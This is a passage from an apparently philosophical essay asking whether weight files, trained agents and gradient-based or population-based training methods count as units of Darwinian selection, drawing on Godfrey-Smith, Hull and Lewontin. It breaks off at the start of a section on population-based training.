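A single weight is a poor candidate. When the program copies a whole file, no weight can spread without the rest, so the file resembles the genome of an asexual species. Someone could still calculate an average fitness for each value of a weight, but Sober and Lewontin's objection would apply even more strongly than it does to S, because a weight's effect depends on thousands or millions of others. A part that the program copies separately, such as a reward module, might itself be a replicator.

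At first sight, a weight file does well on Dawkins's criteria. It can last as long as someone stores it, a program can make as many copies as there is room for, and the copies are normally exact. The file needs a program to copy it, but this doesn't disqualify it, since DNA also needs cellular machinery to be copied.

Training poses a difficulty because it changes the copy almost at once. A type defined by identical weights usually lasts only until the next gradient update, while one defined by similar behaviour may last much longer. The looser standard is reasonable, since two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same policy. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs.

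In 1966, Williams defined a gene as hereditary information on which selection acts several or many times faster than the information changes by itself. Applying this test to agents means comparing the pace of copying with the pace of training. Suppose two lines of agents differ by 0.2 in how often they leave the last apple in a patch. If training removes a tenth of the difference between one round of copying and the next, about 0.07 remains after ten rounds, so selection has time to favour one line. If training removes nine tenths, only 0.02 remains after a single round, and selection can hardly accumulate.

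Selection can occur despite rapid change. When an infection begins, certain immune cells mutate at a very high rate, and those that bind best to the invader multiply. Hull and his colleagues accept this as a selection process, even though the body normally keeps mutation rates low and all the progress is lost when the organism dies. Training differs because it pushes agents toward higher reward, which could make separate lines behave the same way and leave few differences for selection to act on.

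Hyperparameters are more like genes than weights are. In Wang and colleagues' orchard experiment, the program altered the hyperparameters when it copied an agent, and they then stayed fixed while the agent learned, which is roughly what biologists expect of DNA. The learning rate is an active replicator in Dawkins's sense because, although it does not affect how an agent plays its current game, it affects what the agent learns and so its later chances of being copied.

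Learning also weakens Dawkins's second reason for excluding organisms, because an agent's experience in a game alters the weights that the program later copies. The weights that spread may therefore differ from the weights that earned the score. The running policy is still not a replicator, because the training program uses a record of play to calculate a change to the weights and doesn't copy the play itself.

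Under Wang and colleagues' scoring rule, about half of an agent's score comes from episodes more than 690 games old. The agent has kept learning since then, and the program copies only its latest weights. The interactor was therefore a series of slightly different policies, of which only the last is the replicator. An agent that has recently become worse can still be copied because of its old successes. Xu and colleagues avoid most of this mismatch by testing their language models on separate problems before deciding which to copy.

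Lloyd's question about adaptations needs more care with agents than with animals. When biologists find a complex trait that fits its environment, they have good reason to suspect a history of selection. But gradient updates can fit a single agent to its environment just as well, even if that agent has never been copied. Perolat and colleagues' lone agent learned to harvest sustainably with no rivals to replace. So a well-designed behaviour in a trained population isn't by itself a sign that selection produced it.

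If we distinguish replicators from interactors, we don't have to choose between the file and the agent at play, because selection can involve both. But the distinction doesn't determine how closely a copy must still resemble its source after training. On Hull's definition, a thing either passes on its structure or does not, whereas a trained copy can resemble its parent almost completely, not at all, or to any degree in between. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection doesn't need replicators, since it can work on offspring that resemble their parents only imperfectly.

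## Can something be a unit of selection to a degree?

Resemblance between parents and offspring comes in degrees, and so do the other conditions on Lewontin's list. Godfrey-Smith (2009) bases his account in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* on this. He calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and each member a Darwinian individual. The members can be organisms, cells, chromosomes or groups.

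A minimal Darwinian population has variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. A paradigm population also has the features that let selection build new and complicated traits. A marginal population only roughly meets the minimal conditions. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a symposium with the same title as the book, Sterelny gives the cells of a worker ant as an example of a minimal population. They mutate, they divide into cells like themselves, and some variants divide more than others, but their potential for change is very limited. A buffalo herd that grows and splits in two is a marginal case, because it is unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have.

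### Reproduction without replicators

Godfrey-Smith argues that a population can evolve without replicators. In one of his examples, no two individuals ever have exactly the same height. No height then persists from one generation to the next, but the population can still become taller if tall parents have more offspring and those offspring are taller than average. He also imagines organisms that break down their genes after using them to make proteins, then rebuild the genes from the proteins just before reproducing. No unbroken chain of DNA copies would link parents to offspring, but the population could still evolve.

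Sterelny accepts that selection can occur without replicators but doubts that it can achieve much. Complicated traits arise from many small improvements, so inheritance has to be accurate enough to preserve each one. As far as he can see, every feasible form of accurate inheritance depends on replication, at least indirectly. His objection therefore concerns paradigm populations more than minimal ones.

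Godfrey-Smith does require reproduction, though he defines it loosely. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions descended from one plant through asexual seeds are parts of a single scattered organism, because they are genetically identical. Godfrey-Smith replies that, by this reasoning, a bacterium that divides without mutating has not reproduced, although bacteria clearly evolve. Exact duplicates can be separate individuals as long as we know which came from which and roughly where each one ends, as we do with two identical checkpoints.

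A parent doesn't have to contribute any material either. A retrovirus such as HIV makes an infected cell build new virus particles out of the cell's own materials. A prion, a misfolded protein that causes other proteins of the same kind to misfold in the same way, is a more doubtful case because it reshapes something that already exists. Overwriting a weak agent is closer to what a virus does. The agent's slot in the computer's memory was already there, but the program replaces the whole parameter set, whereas a prion changes only how a protein is folded.

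Requiring reproduction excludes some well-adapted things. Certain acacia trees grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. The combination works as a unit but doesn't reproduce as one, because a young acacia may get its ants from anywhere. Sterelny thinks Dawkins and Hull handle this case better, since Dawkins's vehicles and Hull's interactors don't have to reproduce. Godfrey-Smith answers that the trees and the ants are two evolving populations, each part of the other's environment, and that this explains the combination without making it a unit of selection.

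Prieto's recent review, *Individuality and Selection Redux*, lists several theorists who argue that selection can act on things that don't form lines of parents and offspring. One proposed example is a pattern of interaction that recurs in each generation when the right organisms come together. By that reasoning, a way of cooperating that one team after another rediscovers might qualify as a unit of selection, though it would not on Godfrey-Smith's view.

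### Five properties of a population

Godfrey-Smith proposes several properties that make a population more or less Darwinian, and suggests thinking of each as a scale from 0 to 1.

**Fidelity of heredity (H)** is how reliably offspring resemble their parents. If fidelity is too low, a population can't keep its improvements. Suppose a rare variant leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals, but 60 percent of them lack the trait that made it successful. The variant's share of the population is multiplied by about 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 each generation, so it dies out. Perfect fidelity isn't ideal either, because copying errors are a source of new variants.

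**Abundance of variation (V)** is how much the members differ. All Red Delicious apple trees come from cuttings that trace back to a single tree in Iowa, so an orchard of them has little variation for selection to act on. It still has some, because mutations accumulate as a plant grows.

**Competition (α)** is the extent to which one member's reproductive success reduces that of the others. Possums on the same hill compete for food and shelter, but possums on two hills separated by a city hardly affect one another, so they are less clearly a single population. Selection can still happen when α is low, as with the two strains of bacteria that have more than enough food, but a successful variant then doesn't displace the others.

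**Smoothness of the fitness landscape (C)** is the extent to which small changes in a trait cause small changes in fitness. A well-known model of the evolution of the eye assumes that each slight improvement in sharpness brings a slight advantage. If the intermediate stages were worse than having no eye, selection could not build an eye step by step.

**Dependence on intrinsic character (S)** is the extent to which differences in reproduction come from the members themselves rather than their circumstances. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has a large family, the difference is entirely extrinsic. Offspring can also inherit a circumstance such as location, as when possums settle near where they were born. The population can then shift towards better ground, but little else will change.

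A cell in an animal embryo shows how S can fall through evolution. Whether its descendants become eggs or sperm depends mainly on its position, so dividing faster doesn't by itself get a mutant cell into the next generation. Godfrey-Smith uses the term "de-Darwinizing" for this change, in which cells became worse Darwinian individuals as animals became better ones.

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of Godfrey-Smith's book, Burian (2010) explains that Godfrey-Smith treats drift as what happens towards the low end of the S and C scales, not as a force opposed to selection.

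Sterelny doubts that intrinsic character matters in itself. Living behind a deep dam is a relation between a beaver and its surroundings, yet dams evolved because some beavers built better ones than others. He thinks evolution can go further when the causes of resemblance between parents and offspring are internal to them, even if the traits themselves are not. This distinction is useful for agents that play in teams, because a copy can inherit an agent's ability to make its teammates generous but not its luck in getting generous teammates.

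### A bacterium, a virus, a herd and a human

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, can reproduce with its own machinery and has no parts that can do so. A collective reproducer, such as a human, has parts that can also reproduce. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus or a gene, relies on machinery outside itself. Some cases fall in between, such as mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and now live inside cells. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, a forum post about the scheme, quotes a passage from the book in which Godfrey-Smith places them partway from simple to scaffolded.

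For collectives, he adds three measures that indicate how far the whole reproduces, as opposed to its parts. Bottleneck (B) is the degree to which each new collective starts small. Division of reproductive labour (G) is the degree to which only certain members reproduce. Integration (I) is how much the members depend on one another and work as a whole.

| | Kind of reproducer | B | G | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
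| Bacterium | simple | – | – | – |
| Virus | scaffolded | – | – | – |
| Buffalo herd | collective, marginal | low | low | low |
| Human | collective | high | high | high |

The bacterium and the virus have no scores because they are not collectives. A human starts as one cell, so a mutation in that cell reaches the whole body and can make the person differ from both parents. When a buffalo herd splits, each half is a large sample of the old herd, so the two halves are likely to be much alike. Many of the buffalo can breed, but only a few human cells can give rise to eggs or sperm. A human's organs can't survive outside the body, whereas a buffalo can leave its herd.

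### What binds a population together

Competition seems too broad to define a population by itself. Mice and ants that eat the same seeds reduce one another's chances of reproducing, but biologists don't count them as one population. Matthewson (2015), in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, agrees with Godfrey-Smith that competition over reproduction is essential, but adds an element based on the biologist Alan Templeton's idea of exchangeability. Roughly, two organisms are exchangeable if the descendants of either could take the place of the other's. A mouse's descendants could replace another mouse's, but not an ant's.

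The amendment helps separate two kinds of competition among trained agents. Suppose a program trains predators and prey in the same game, but replaces predators only with copies of predators and prey only with copies of prey. The predators and prey are two populations because a predator's descendants can never take a prey agent's slot, even though its success lowers the prey's scores. Two predators that never meet still belong to the same population if the program can overwrite either with a copy of the other.

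Matthewson compares his account with two alternatives. Millstein defines a population by the causal interactions among its members, while Stegenga, in *Population Pluralism and Natural Selection*, argues that many different relations can make a group of individuals evolve together. For trained agents, the best starting point for defining a population is probably the rule for which agents can replace which, because it determines whose descendants can displace whose. Interactions during play still matter because they affect the scores.

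### Too much for one number

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (O'Connor, 2012), another review of the book, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor objects that a single number can't capture properties this complicated. An animal may inherit some traits faithfully and others hardly at all, so it isn't clear what its population's H would be. She also imagines two populations, one with a fitness landscape that is moderately smooth throughout and one with a landscape that is half flat and half rugged. They could have the same average C but would evolve quite differently.

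Godfrey-Smith anticipated this difficulty. He calls the scheme a "heuristic device" and is willing to use rough scores such as high, intermediate and low. O'Connor replies that rough scores don't help with her two landscapes, since neither is obviously smoother. Adding more measures would separate them, but the scheme would lose the simplicity that makes it useful. She still thinks the scheme is useful for seeing why some populations evolve more readily than others.

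A narrower use of the scheme avoids much of the problem. Testing whether selection made agents cooperative requires H for cooperation, not an average over everything the agents do. C matters mainly for the policies that the population has or could soon reach. If all of these policies lie on a flat part of the landscape, selection can't favour any of them, however rugged the rest is.

Prieto argues that debates about evolutionary individuals are often really about evolvability, the capacity to produce new adaptations. A population with low scores may have little of this capacity but still be under selection.

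### The five properties in a training run

Training runs are easier to measure than wild populations, because a program can log every copy and replay every checkpoint.

For H, a researcher can use heritability, the slope of the regression of offspring on parent. Right after exact copying, this slope is 1 for every trait, so it is more useful to compare the parent when it was copied with its offspring just before the next round of copying, when the program evaluates the offspring. By then, the slope might still be near 1 for a setting that training leaves alone, such as the learning rate, but have dropped close to 0 for cooperation.

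V is the spread of behaviour among the agents when the program decides which ones to copy. To measure it, a researcher can give every agent the same set of observations and compare the actions they choose, which is more informative than comparing their weights. The researcher can also usefully count how many of the original agents still have descendants. If one agent's descendants fill every slot, the only variation left is what has arisen since that ancestor.

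A fixed number of slots makes α high. If there are 50 slots and one agent gets an extra copy, the others have one fewer slot between them. If the program instead copied every agent that reached a certain score and opened a new slot each time, one agent's success would not reduce the slots available to the others, and α would be close to zero.

To estimate C, a researcher can alter a policy slightly and see how much the expected number of copies changes. The result depends on the copying rule as much as on the game. Suppose the program copies only the top five agents. An agent in sixth place that improves by one apple may go from no copies to one, but an agent in thirtieth place may gain nothing from the same improvement. Noise in the scores makes this jump less abrupt, because an agent near the cutoff then has some chance of falling on either side of it.

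Luck in match-ups lowers S. Suppose that agents' long-run average returns vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_a$, and that luck with teammates and maps adds a standard deviation of $\sigma_m$ in any one episode. If the program averages $n$ independent episodes, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the agents themselves is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_m^2/n}$$

With $\sigma_a = 10$ apples and $\sigma_m = 30$, this share is 0.10 for a single episode and about 0.92 for an average of 100. It is a reasonable stand-in for S if scores determine copying. But averaging works only if luck changes from one episode to the next. If the program always sends one line of agents to the richest orchard, that line will multiply without being any better, like possums born in a good spot.

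The measures for collectives apply to teams if a program builds new teams from old ones. B is high if the program makes a new team by copying one network into every position, and low if it takes many networks from the old team. G is high if the program copies only certain members. I is high if removing one member ruins the performance of the rest.

### Does it matter that a program does the copying?

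Every agent is a scaffolded reproducer, because a training program does the copying. This might seem to disqualify agents as units of selection, since they don't actively reproduce and would leave no descendants without the program.

The biologist David Queller, another contributor to the symposium, argues that relying on outside machinery is too common to disqualify anything. A cowbird lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, which raise its young. Male animals depend heavily on the machinery inside the female's egg, yet nobody denies that selection acts on males. Queller thinks he is disagreeing with Godfrey-Smith, but Godfrey-Smith replies that he never thought scaffolding made evolution marginal. He calls HIV a "paradigm evolver". He thinks scaffolded reproduction is fragile, but that evolution can proceed as usual while the scaffolding is present.

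Selection depends on differences between members of a population. If every agent can use the same copying program, the program's existence can't explain why one agent leaves more copies than another. The explanation has to come from differences between the agents, from their circumstances or from chance.

A training program copies agents as a cell copies a virus, but it also selects which agents to copy, much as a breeder selects which dogs to mate. S is zero if the program selects at random, and can be high if it selects by a score that reflects how the agents behave.

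Scaffolding can create Darwinian populations. In *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, Bourrat describes a model in which a structure imposed from outside gives groups variation, heredity and differences in fitness that they would not otherwise have. The groups can later produce these properties themselves.

Scaffolding limits what can evolve. A virus can improve its own reproduction by evolving better ways of entering cells. In an ordinary training run, the program fixes how copying works and how many slots there are, and an agent can affect its chances of being copied only through its score.

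## Does gradient descent select among parameter settings?

Training by repeated gradient updates is usually called gradient descent. "Descent" refers to lowering a measure of error, called the loss, but the same method raises an agent's return when the sign is reversed. Over thousands of updates, better parameter settings replace bad ones. This looks enough like selection that several recent papers treat the two as versions of one process.

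### One network and no population

The case against calling gradient descent selection is that Lewontin's conditions apply to populations, and a network trained on its own has only one parameter set at any moment. There are no other parameter sets for it to differ from or leave more offspring than.

Calling each updated parameter set the offspring of the one before does not make gradient descent a form of selection, because every parent then leaves exactly one offspring. With only one parent in each generation, there is no variation, so the covariance term of the Price equation is zero and all of the improvement counts as transmission change. This fits the view that gradient descent is development within a lineage, more like an animal growing up than a species evolving.

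The program calculates the gradient from a record of how the current network behaved. It never builds or runs networks with slightly different weights, so even if someone describes the gradient as comparing the current parameter set with these neighbours, there was no competition between them.

### Persistence in place of reproduction

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, agrees that natural selection in Lewontin's sense needs a population that reproduces. He argues that it belongs to a wider class of processes, which he calls cumulative selection. A system undergoes cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

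- the values of its features vary randomly over time (variation);
- different states of the system last for different lengths of time (differential persistence);
- the persistence of the current state is similar to that of recent states (memory).

One of his examples, adapted from Dawkins, is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each, which has to reach a target phrase. If every wheel spins again each second, the phrase takes about $10^{25}$ years to appear. If each wheel stops when it reaches the right letter, the phrase appears in about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to stop in order. There is only one lock and it never reproduces, but it still reaches an extremely improbable state by random variation.

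Arthur shows that his conditions reduce to Lewontin's in a reproducing population, where a trait persists by being passed to offspring. He excludes sieves because they generate no new variation.

Arthur applies the conditions to a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Each update uses a random sample of the training data, so the parameters vary randomly. Parameter values far from the optimum produce large gradients and change quickly, while values near it produce small gradients and persist. The learning rate is small, so each state resembles the one before.

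He considers the objection that the variation isn't random, because the gradient directs it towards lower loss. He replies that counting such biased searches as cumulative selection does little harm. He compares them to selective breeding, which satisfies Lewontin's conditions even though people don't call it natural selection.

The comparison between gradient descent and breeding is weak. A breeder who wants faster dogs chooses which dogs mate, but this doesn't make a given pair's puppies more likely to carry new mutations for speed. Breeding biases which variants reproduce, whereas gradient descent biases how the new variant differs from the old one. Arthur's first condition leaves that difference to chance.

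Persistence doesn't explain the improvement either. Suppose a single parameter $x$ lies between 0 and $\pi$, and the loss is $\cos x$. The loss is highest at 0 and lowest at $\pi$, and the gradient is zero at both. If the program used the gradient to set the size of each step but chose the direction at random, $x$ would slow down near either end, and from a random start it would be as likely to settle near the worst value as near the best. Gradient descent reaches $\pi$ because its steps point that way. It would do so even without randomness, if the program computed each gradient from the full training data.

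Arthur says he includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas, and he leaves them out of his table of positive examples. A simpler training method fits his account better, in which a program changes the weights at random, tests the result, and undoes the change if the score falls. The changes are blind, and the network improves only because good changes last longer than bad ones.

### Frank's law

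Other arguments start from mathematics. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, argues that natural selection and most learning algorithms have the same form:

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of parameters or, in a population, of average trait values. The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance with respect to each of them. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ rescales the force, so the same slope can produce a large change in one direction and a small change in another. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ covers changes that don't come directly from the force, such as momentum, which keeps an algorithm moving in the direction of its earlier steps. The noise $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ averages to zero.

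Frank derives the law from the Price equation. The covariance between fitness and a trait equals the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness on the trait. In the earlier example of four policies, the variance of their cooperation rates is 0.05 and the slope is 3, so the covariance is 0.15, as before. With several traits, the variance becomes a matrix $\mathbf{M}$ of variances and covariances. The transmission change becomes $\mathbf{b}$, and Frank adds the noise term to complete the law.

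To get from a population to a single network, he shrinks the population towards a point, so that the slope of the line fitted through its members becomes the gradient at that point. But the variance also goes to zero, so its product with the slope is zero. In biological terms, as Otwinowski and LaMont (2019) state in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, there is no selection when a population has no variation left.

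Frank gets around this by replacing the variance with some other measure of how far to move, which in plain gradient descent is the learning rate. If a single network has a gradient of 3 for some parameter and a learning rate of 0.05, the parameter also moves by 0.15. But a programmer chose the network's 0.05, whereas the 0.05 for the four policies measures how much real policies differed, and their mean moved because one policy left no copies and another left two.

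Frank presents the law as a "notational partition" of change, not an empirical hypothesis. He sees its value in showing how different methods are related. For instance, Newton's method sets $\mathbf{M}$ from the curvature of the performance function, while Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks, combines a metric with momentum.

The law covers so many processes that fitting it is poor evidence that a particular process is selection. It also covers Bayesian updating, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the data and then rescales the results to add up to one. Diagnoses don't reproduce, but a doctor who revises the odds of two diagnoses after a blood test follows the same equation as a population under selection.

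### Optimisers derived from a population

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) criticises Frank's law as "taxonomic rather than generative". The law can sort an algorithm into parts but doesn't identify an evolving population that would behave like the algorithm. Grimmer instead starts with a model of a population and derives optimisers from it.

The organisms in his model reproduce asexually, and their genotypes are lists of numbers, much like the weights of a network. In each generation, fitter genotypes become more common, and blind mutation adds random noise with variance $\mu^2$ to every number. Grimmer follows a small cluster of similar genotypes with a bell-shaped distribution. If the cluster's variance in generation $g$ is $\sigma_g^2$, selection moves its average genotype by approximately

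$$\sigma_g^2 \, \nabla \log F$$

where $F$ is fitness. This is a gradient step with the variance as the learning rate. A cluster with more variation gives selection more to work on, so it moves faster.

Mutation keeps widening the cluster, and the approximation fails once the cluster is too wide. Grimmer therefore follows only a randomly chosen part of it. The average of that part is usually a little off-centre, and this random shift plays the role of genetic drift. Its variance has to be

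$$w_g^2 = \mu^2 - (\sigma_{g+1}^2 - \sigma_g^2)$$

If $\mu^2$ is 0.0001, the variance of the drift is 0.0001 when the learning rate stays at 0.0010 and 0.0002 when it falls to 0.0009 in one step. The learning rate can't rise above 0.0011 in one step, because mutation can't widen the cluster any faster.

Adding the right noise turns many standard optimisers into faithful simulations of this population. Training usually lowers the learning rate over time without adding this noise, so an ordinary run isn't such a simulation. The randomness from sampling the training data is separate from this noise, because in Grimmer's model it corresponds to an environment that changes from one generation to the next.

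Adam needs more changes to resemble evolution. Its momentum can keep changing the parameters even when the current gradient is zero, whereas a population with no selection pressure can change only by drift. Grimmer alters Adam so that past gradients can only amplify a current one. In *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, Harper and Safyan (2020) instead treat momentum as a simple model of memory between generations, such as epigenetic inheritance, in which organisms pass on chemical marks that affect how their genes work. Whether Adam resembles evolution therefore depends partly on what the modeller allows organisms to inherit.

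Grimmer's derivation is a stronger result than a resemblance between formulas, because it specifies a population that would follow the algorithm's path. But the weights in the simulation represent only the average of a cluster of organisms, and the program doesn't store or run any of those organisms.

If the weights instead represent a single organism, the variance is zero and the gradient step disappears. In this case, which Grimmer discusses, each line of descent wanders at random, and selection appears only when the modeller combines many lines and gives more weight to those with higher accumulated fitness. A single training run has only one line, so there are no others to combine it with.

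He insists that the clusters are real groups of individuals, even though the modeller can choose how to divide the population into them. That is true of the population he models, but someone who trains a single network has no population to divide.

### Action probabilities as a population

Perhaps the population is inside the policy. Training makes some of its actions more probable at the expense of others. In evolutionary game theory, which studies populations of individuals that play different strategies against one another, the standard model of such a change is the replicator dynamics:

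$$\dot{\pi}(a) = \pi(a)\,[u(a) - \bar{u}]$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the share of the population that plays strategy $a$, $\dot{\pi}(a)$ is how fast that share changes, $u(a)$ is the payoff from playing $a$, and $\bar{u}$ is the average payoff. A strategy spreads when its payoff is above average. The same equation can describe one learner if $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the learner picks action $a$.

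Börgers and Sarin showed in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997) that the average change in a very simple learner matches the replicator equation. After each action, the learner raises that action's probability by the payoff times the probability's distance from 1. Suppose actions A and B each have a probability of 0.5, with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4. If the learner picks A, the probability of A rises to 0.9. If it picks B, the probability of A falls to 0.3. The average is 0.6, an increase of 0.1. The replicator equation gives the same increase, 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6), where 0.6 is the average payoff. Börgers and Sarin proved that when the steps are small, the learner stays close to the replicator path over any fixed period, although the two can differ in the long run.

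Neural networks usually produce action probabilities through a softmax function. The network computes a number called a logit for each action, and the softmax makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare the replicator dynamics with the ordinary gradient update for such a policy, known as softmax policy gradient. In the simplest case, with one situation and a separate logit $y(a)$ for each action, the ordinary update is

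$$y(a) \leftarrow y(a) + \eta\,\pi(a)\,[u(a) - \bar{u}]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Removing the factor $\pi(a)$ gives an update that follows the replicator dynamics when the steps are small. The extra factor makes ordinary training slow to revive an action that has become rare. The table shows how fast the probability of the better of two actions rises under each rule when the actions pay 1 and 0 and the steps are very small.

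| Probability of better action | Replicator dynamics | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

At a probability of 0.5, the replicator dynamics are twice as fast. At 0.01, they are about 50 times as fast.

Hennes and colleagues show the effect in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two coins match. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. A learner that uses softmax policy gradient becomes nearly certain to play heads and then switches to tails too slowly. The delay harms its performance much more if it also has a third action that always loses. Hedge, a learning rule closely related to the replicator dynamics, adapts quickly in both versions.

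Their own algorithm, neural replicator dynamics, drops the extra factor by skipping the part of the gradient that passes through the softmax. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper about software for research on games, describes the resulting update as a discrete step of replicator dynamics whose strategy shares depend on a network's parameters. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that dropping the factor makes updates noisier when a program estimates them from sampled actions. The program divides by each action's probability to correct for how often it samples that action, so the effect of an action with a probability of 0.01 is multiplied by 100. In softmax policy gradient, the extra factor cancels this division.

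Even a policy that follows the replicator dynamics exactly doesn't contain a population in Godfrey-Smith's sense. The shares in the equation are probabilities that one network assigns to actions. When an agent leaves an apple on Monday's run and again on Tuesday's, both acts come from the network, so the second is not the offspring of the first. Any competition here would be between kinds of action, so it wouldn't show that selection acts on parameter settings.

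### What a shared equation shows

A weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a circuit obey the same equation, so engineers can use methods from one to solve problems about the other, even though the two are physically different. Similarly, the equations shared by learning and selection let researchers transfer methods between them, but don't show that they are the same process. Hennes and colleagues used a rule from evolutionary game theory to obtain a learner that adapts faster, and Grimmer's model gives biologists efficient ways to simulate certain populations.

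Stephen Whitelam and colleagues showed in 2021 that changing a network's weights at random, and accepting or rejecting each change according to its effect on the loss, approximates gradient descent with added noise. As Grimmer notes, this explains why the two methods perform similarly in experiments. A graph of the loss alone wouldn't show which method was used, even though the random method tries out real variants and discards most of them, while gradient descent calculates where to go next.

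The equations also match only within certain limits. Grimmer describes a population in a maze, where every genotype in the corridors is equally fit and every genotype in the walls dies. Mutation spreads the population along the corridors until some of its members find the exit. A single network in the middle of a corridor has a gradient of zero, so without noise it stays where it is. Harper and Safyan also point out that the replicator dynamics climb a gradient only in special cases. In rock-paper-scissors, the frequencies of the three strategies cycle forever, so they aren't climbing a gradient.

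The difference matters for explaining what a trained agent does. If an agent trained alone strips the orchard bare, the explanation has to come from the rewards it received and how the updates depended on them. It would be wrong to say that greedy networks displaced restrained ones, because no restrained network ever competed with it.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, a family of methods, are the hardest case to classify. In the version now used on large networks, the program makes many temporary copies of a parameter set, adds different random noise to each, and scores them. It then moves the original parameter set in the direction of the noise that went with high scores.

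Suppose there is one parameter, currently at 0, and two copies with perturbations of +1 and −1. The first scores 3 and the second scores 1. The covariance between perturbation and score is

$$\frac{(+1)(3) + (-1)(1)}{2} - 0 \times 2 = 1$$

The program moves the parameter by the learning rate times this covariance, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the parameter goes from 0 to 0.5. The program then discards both copies.

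This is closer to selection than gradient descent is, because the copies exist, they differ, and each one has to perform the task. If the program set the noise to zero, learning would stop, just as selection stops in a population without variation. The size of the step also agrees with the Price equation. If each copy left offspring in proportion to its score, there would be three offspring at +1 for every one at −1, and their average would also be 0.5.

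After real reproduction, there would be individuals at +1 and others at −1, each resembling its own parent. The evolution strategy instead produces one parameter set at 0.5, a value that neither copy had, and makes the next two copies, at 1.5 and −0.5, from it. Every new copy has the same parentage, so none is more the offspring of the successful copy than any other, and the method therefore fails Lewontin's 1978 condition on inheritance.

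In Hull's terms, each temporary copy resembles an interactor, but its success influences the next parameter set without causing its own weights to be copied. Otwinowski and LaMont make a similar point about two related methods, covariance matrix adaptation and natural evolution strategies. Both repeatedly sample from a bell-shaped distribution and use the samples' scores to shift it, without applying selection or mutation to any individual.

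In recent work on language models, the copies are even more short-lived. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with billions of parameters using only 30 perturbed copies per update. Their program avoids storing 30 models by adding noise to the weights, scoring the result and then removing the noise, which it can regenerate later from a short random seed. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) save computation by giving each copy simple noise that takes little memory. The average over many copies is more complicated than any one copy's noise, so the updated model can differ from the old one in ways that none of the copies did.

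A small change to such a method would restore selection. Otwinowski and LaMont note that some evolution strategies remove every candidate below a cutoff. Suppose the program did this to a larger set of perturbed copies, then made new copies from each survivor separately. Copies at +1 and +2 would have descendants near +1 and +2 respectively, and the two lines could keep competing in later rounds.

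## Are checkpoints selected when weak agents are replaced by copies of strong ones?

In population-based training (PBT), an agent and its copy go on learning separately, so their lineages stay distinct, whereas evolution strategies merge their temporary copies into a single parameter set. PBT is the clearest case of natural selection among the candidates so far, but how much of a run's improvement comes from selection is harder to tell.

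### How the program replaces an agent

Jaderberg and colleagues describe PBT as a repeating cycle. In their experiments with games, each agent goes through these steps:

1. The agent trains by gradient updates under its own hyperparameters.
2. The program averages its returns over the last ten episodes.
3. Once 1 to 10 million steps have passed since its last turn, the program compares the agent with others.
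4. If the agent is weak, the program overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a stronger agent.
5. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws a new value from the original range.
6. Training continues from the copied weights.

They tried two rules for the fourth step. Under truncation selection, the program ranks the agents and replaces any in the bottom fifth with a copy of a random one from the top fifth. Under the other rule, the program compares an agent with another chosen at random, and replaces the first with a copy of the second only if the second's average return is higher and the difference passes a statistical test.

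The comparison runs used the same number of agents, with random hyperparameters and no copying. PBT raised the best agent's average score from 93 to 106 percent of human performance on 15 three-dimensional games, and from 147 to 181 percent on four Atari games. The gain on six small StarCraft II tasks was smaller, from 36 to 39 percent.

### Checking Lewontin's conditions

The agents vary because they start with different weights and hyperparameters and then play different episodes. They also leave different numbers of descendants. Suppose truncation selection compares 40 agents at once and replaces the eight weakest with copies drawn from the eight strongest. If an agent that keeps its slot counts as its own descendant, the eight weakest leave no descendants, the middle 24 leave one each, and the eight strongest leave two each on average.

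A copy starts with exactly its parent's weights, and its hyperparameters change by at most 20 percent unless the program redraws them. For selection to act on checkpoints, this resemblance also has to last until the next comparison. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees of two populations. In the one that learned to generate images, almost every network scored higher than its parent. In the one that played Atari games, some copies scored far below their parents even late in training, so a parent's score was evidently a less reliable guide to its offspring's score there.

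The replicator is the checkpoint, and the interactor is the running policy that earns the score. The checkpoint can include more than the part that earns the score. In the image experiment, each member of the population was a pair of networks, a generator that made pictures and a discriminator that learned to tell them from real ones. The program scored only the generator's pictures but copied both networks, so a discriminator's spread depended on how well it had trained its generator.

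### What a copy has to inherit

Jaderberg and colleagues also ran versions of PBT that copied only part of the checkpoint. The table gives the scores on four of the three-dimensional games, with 20 agents in each population.

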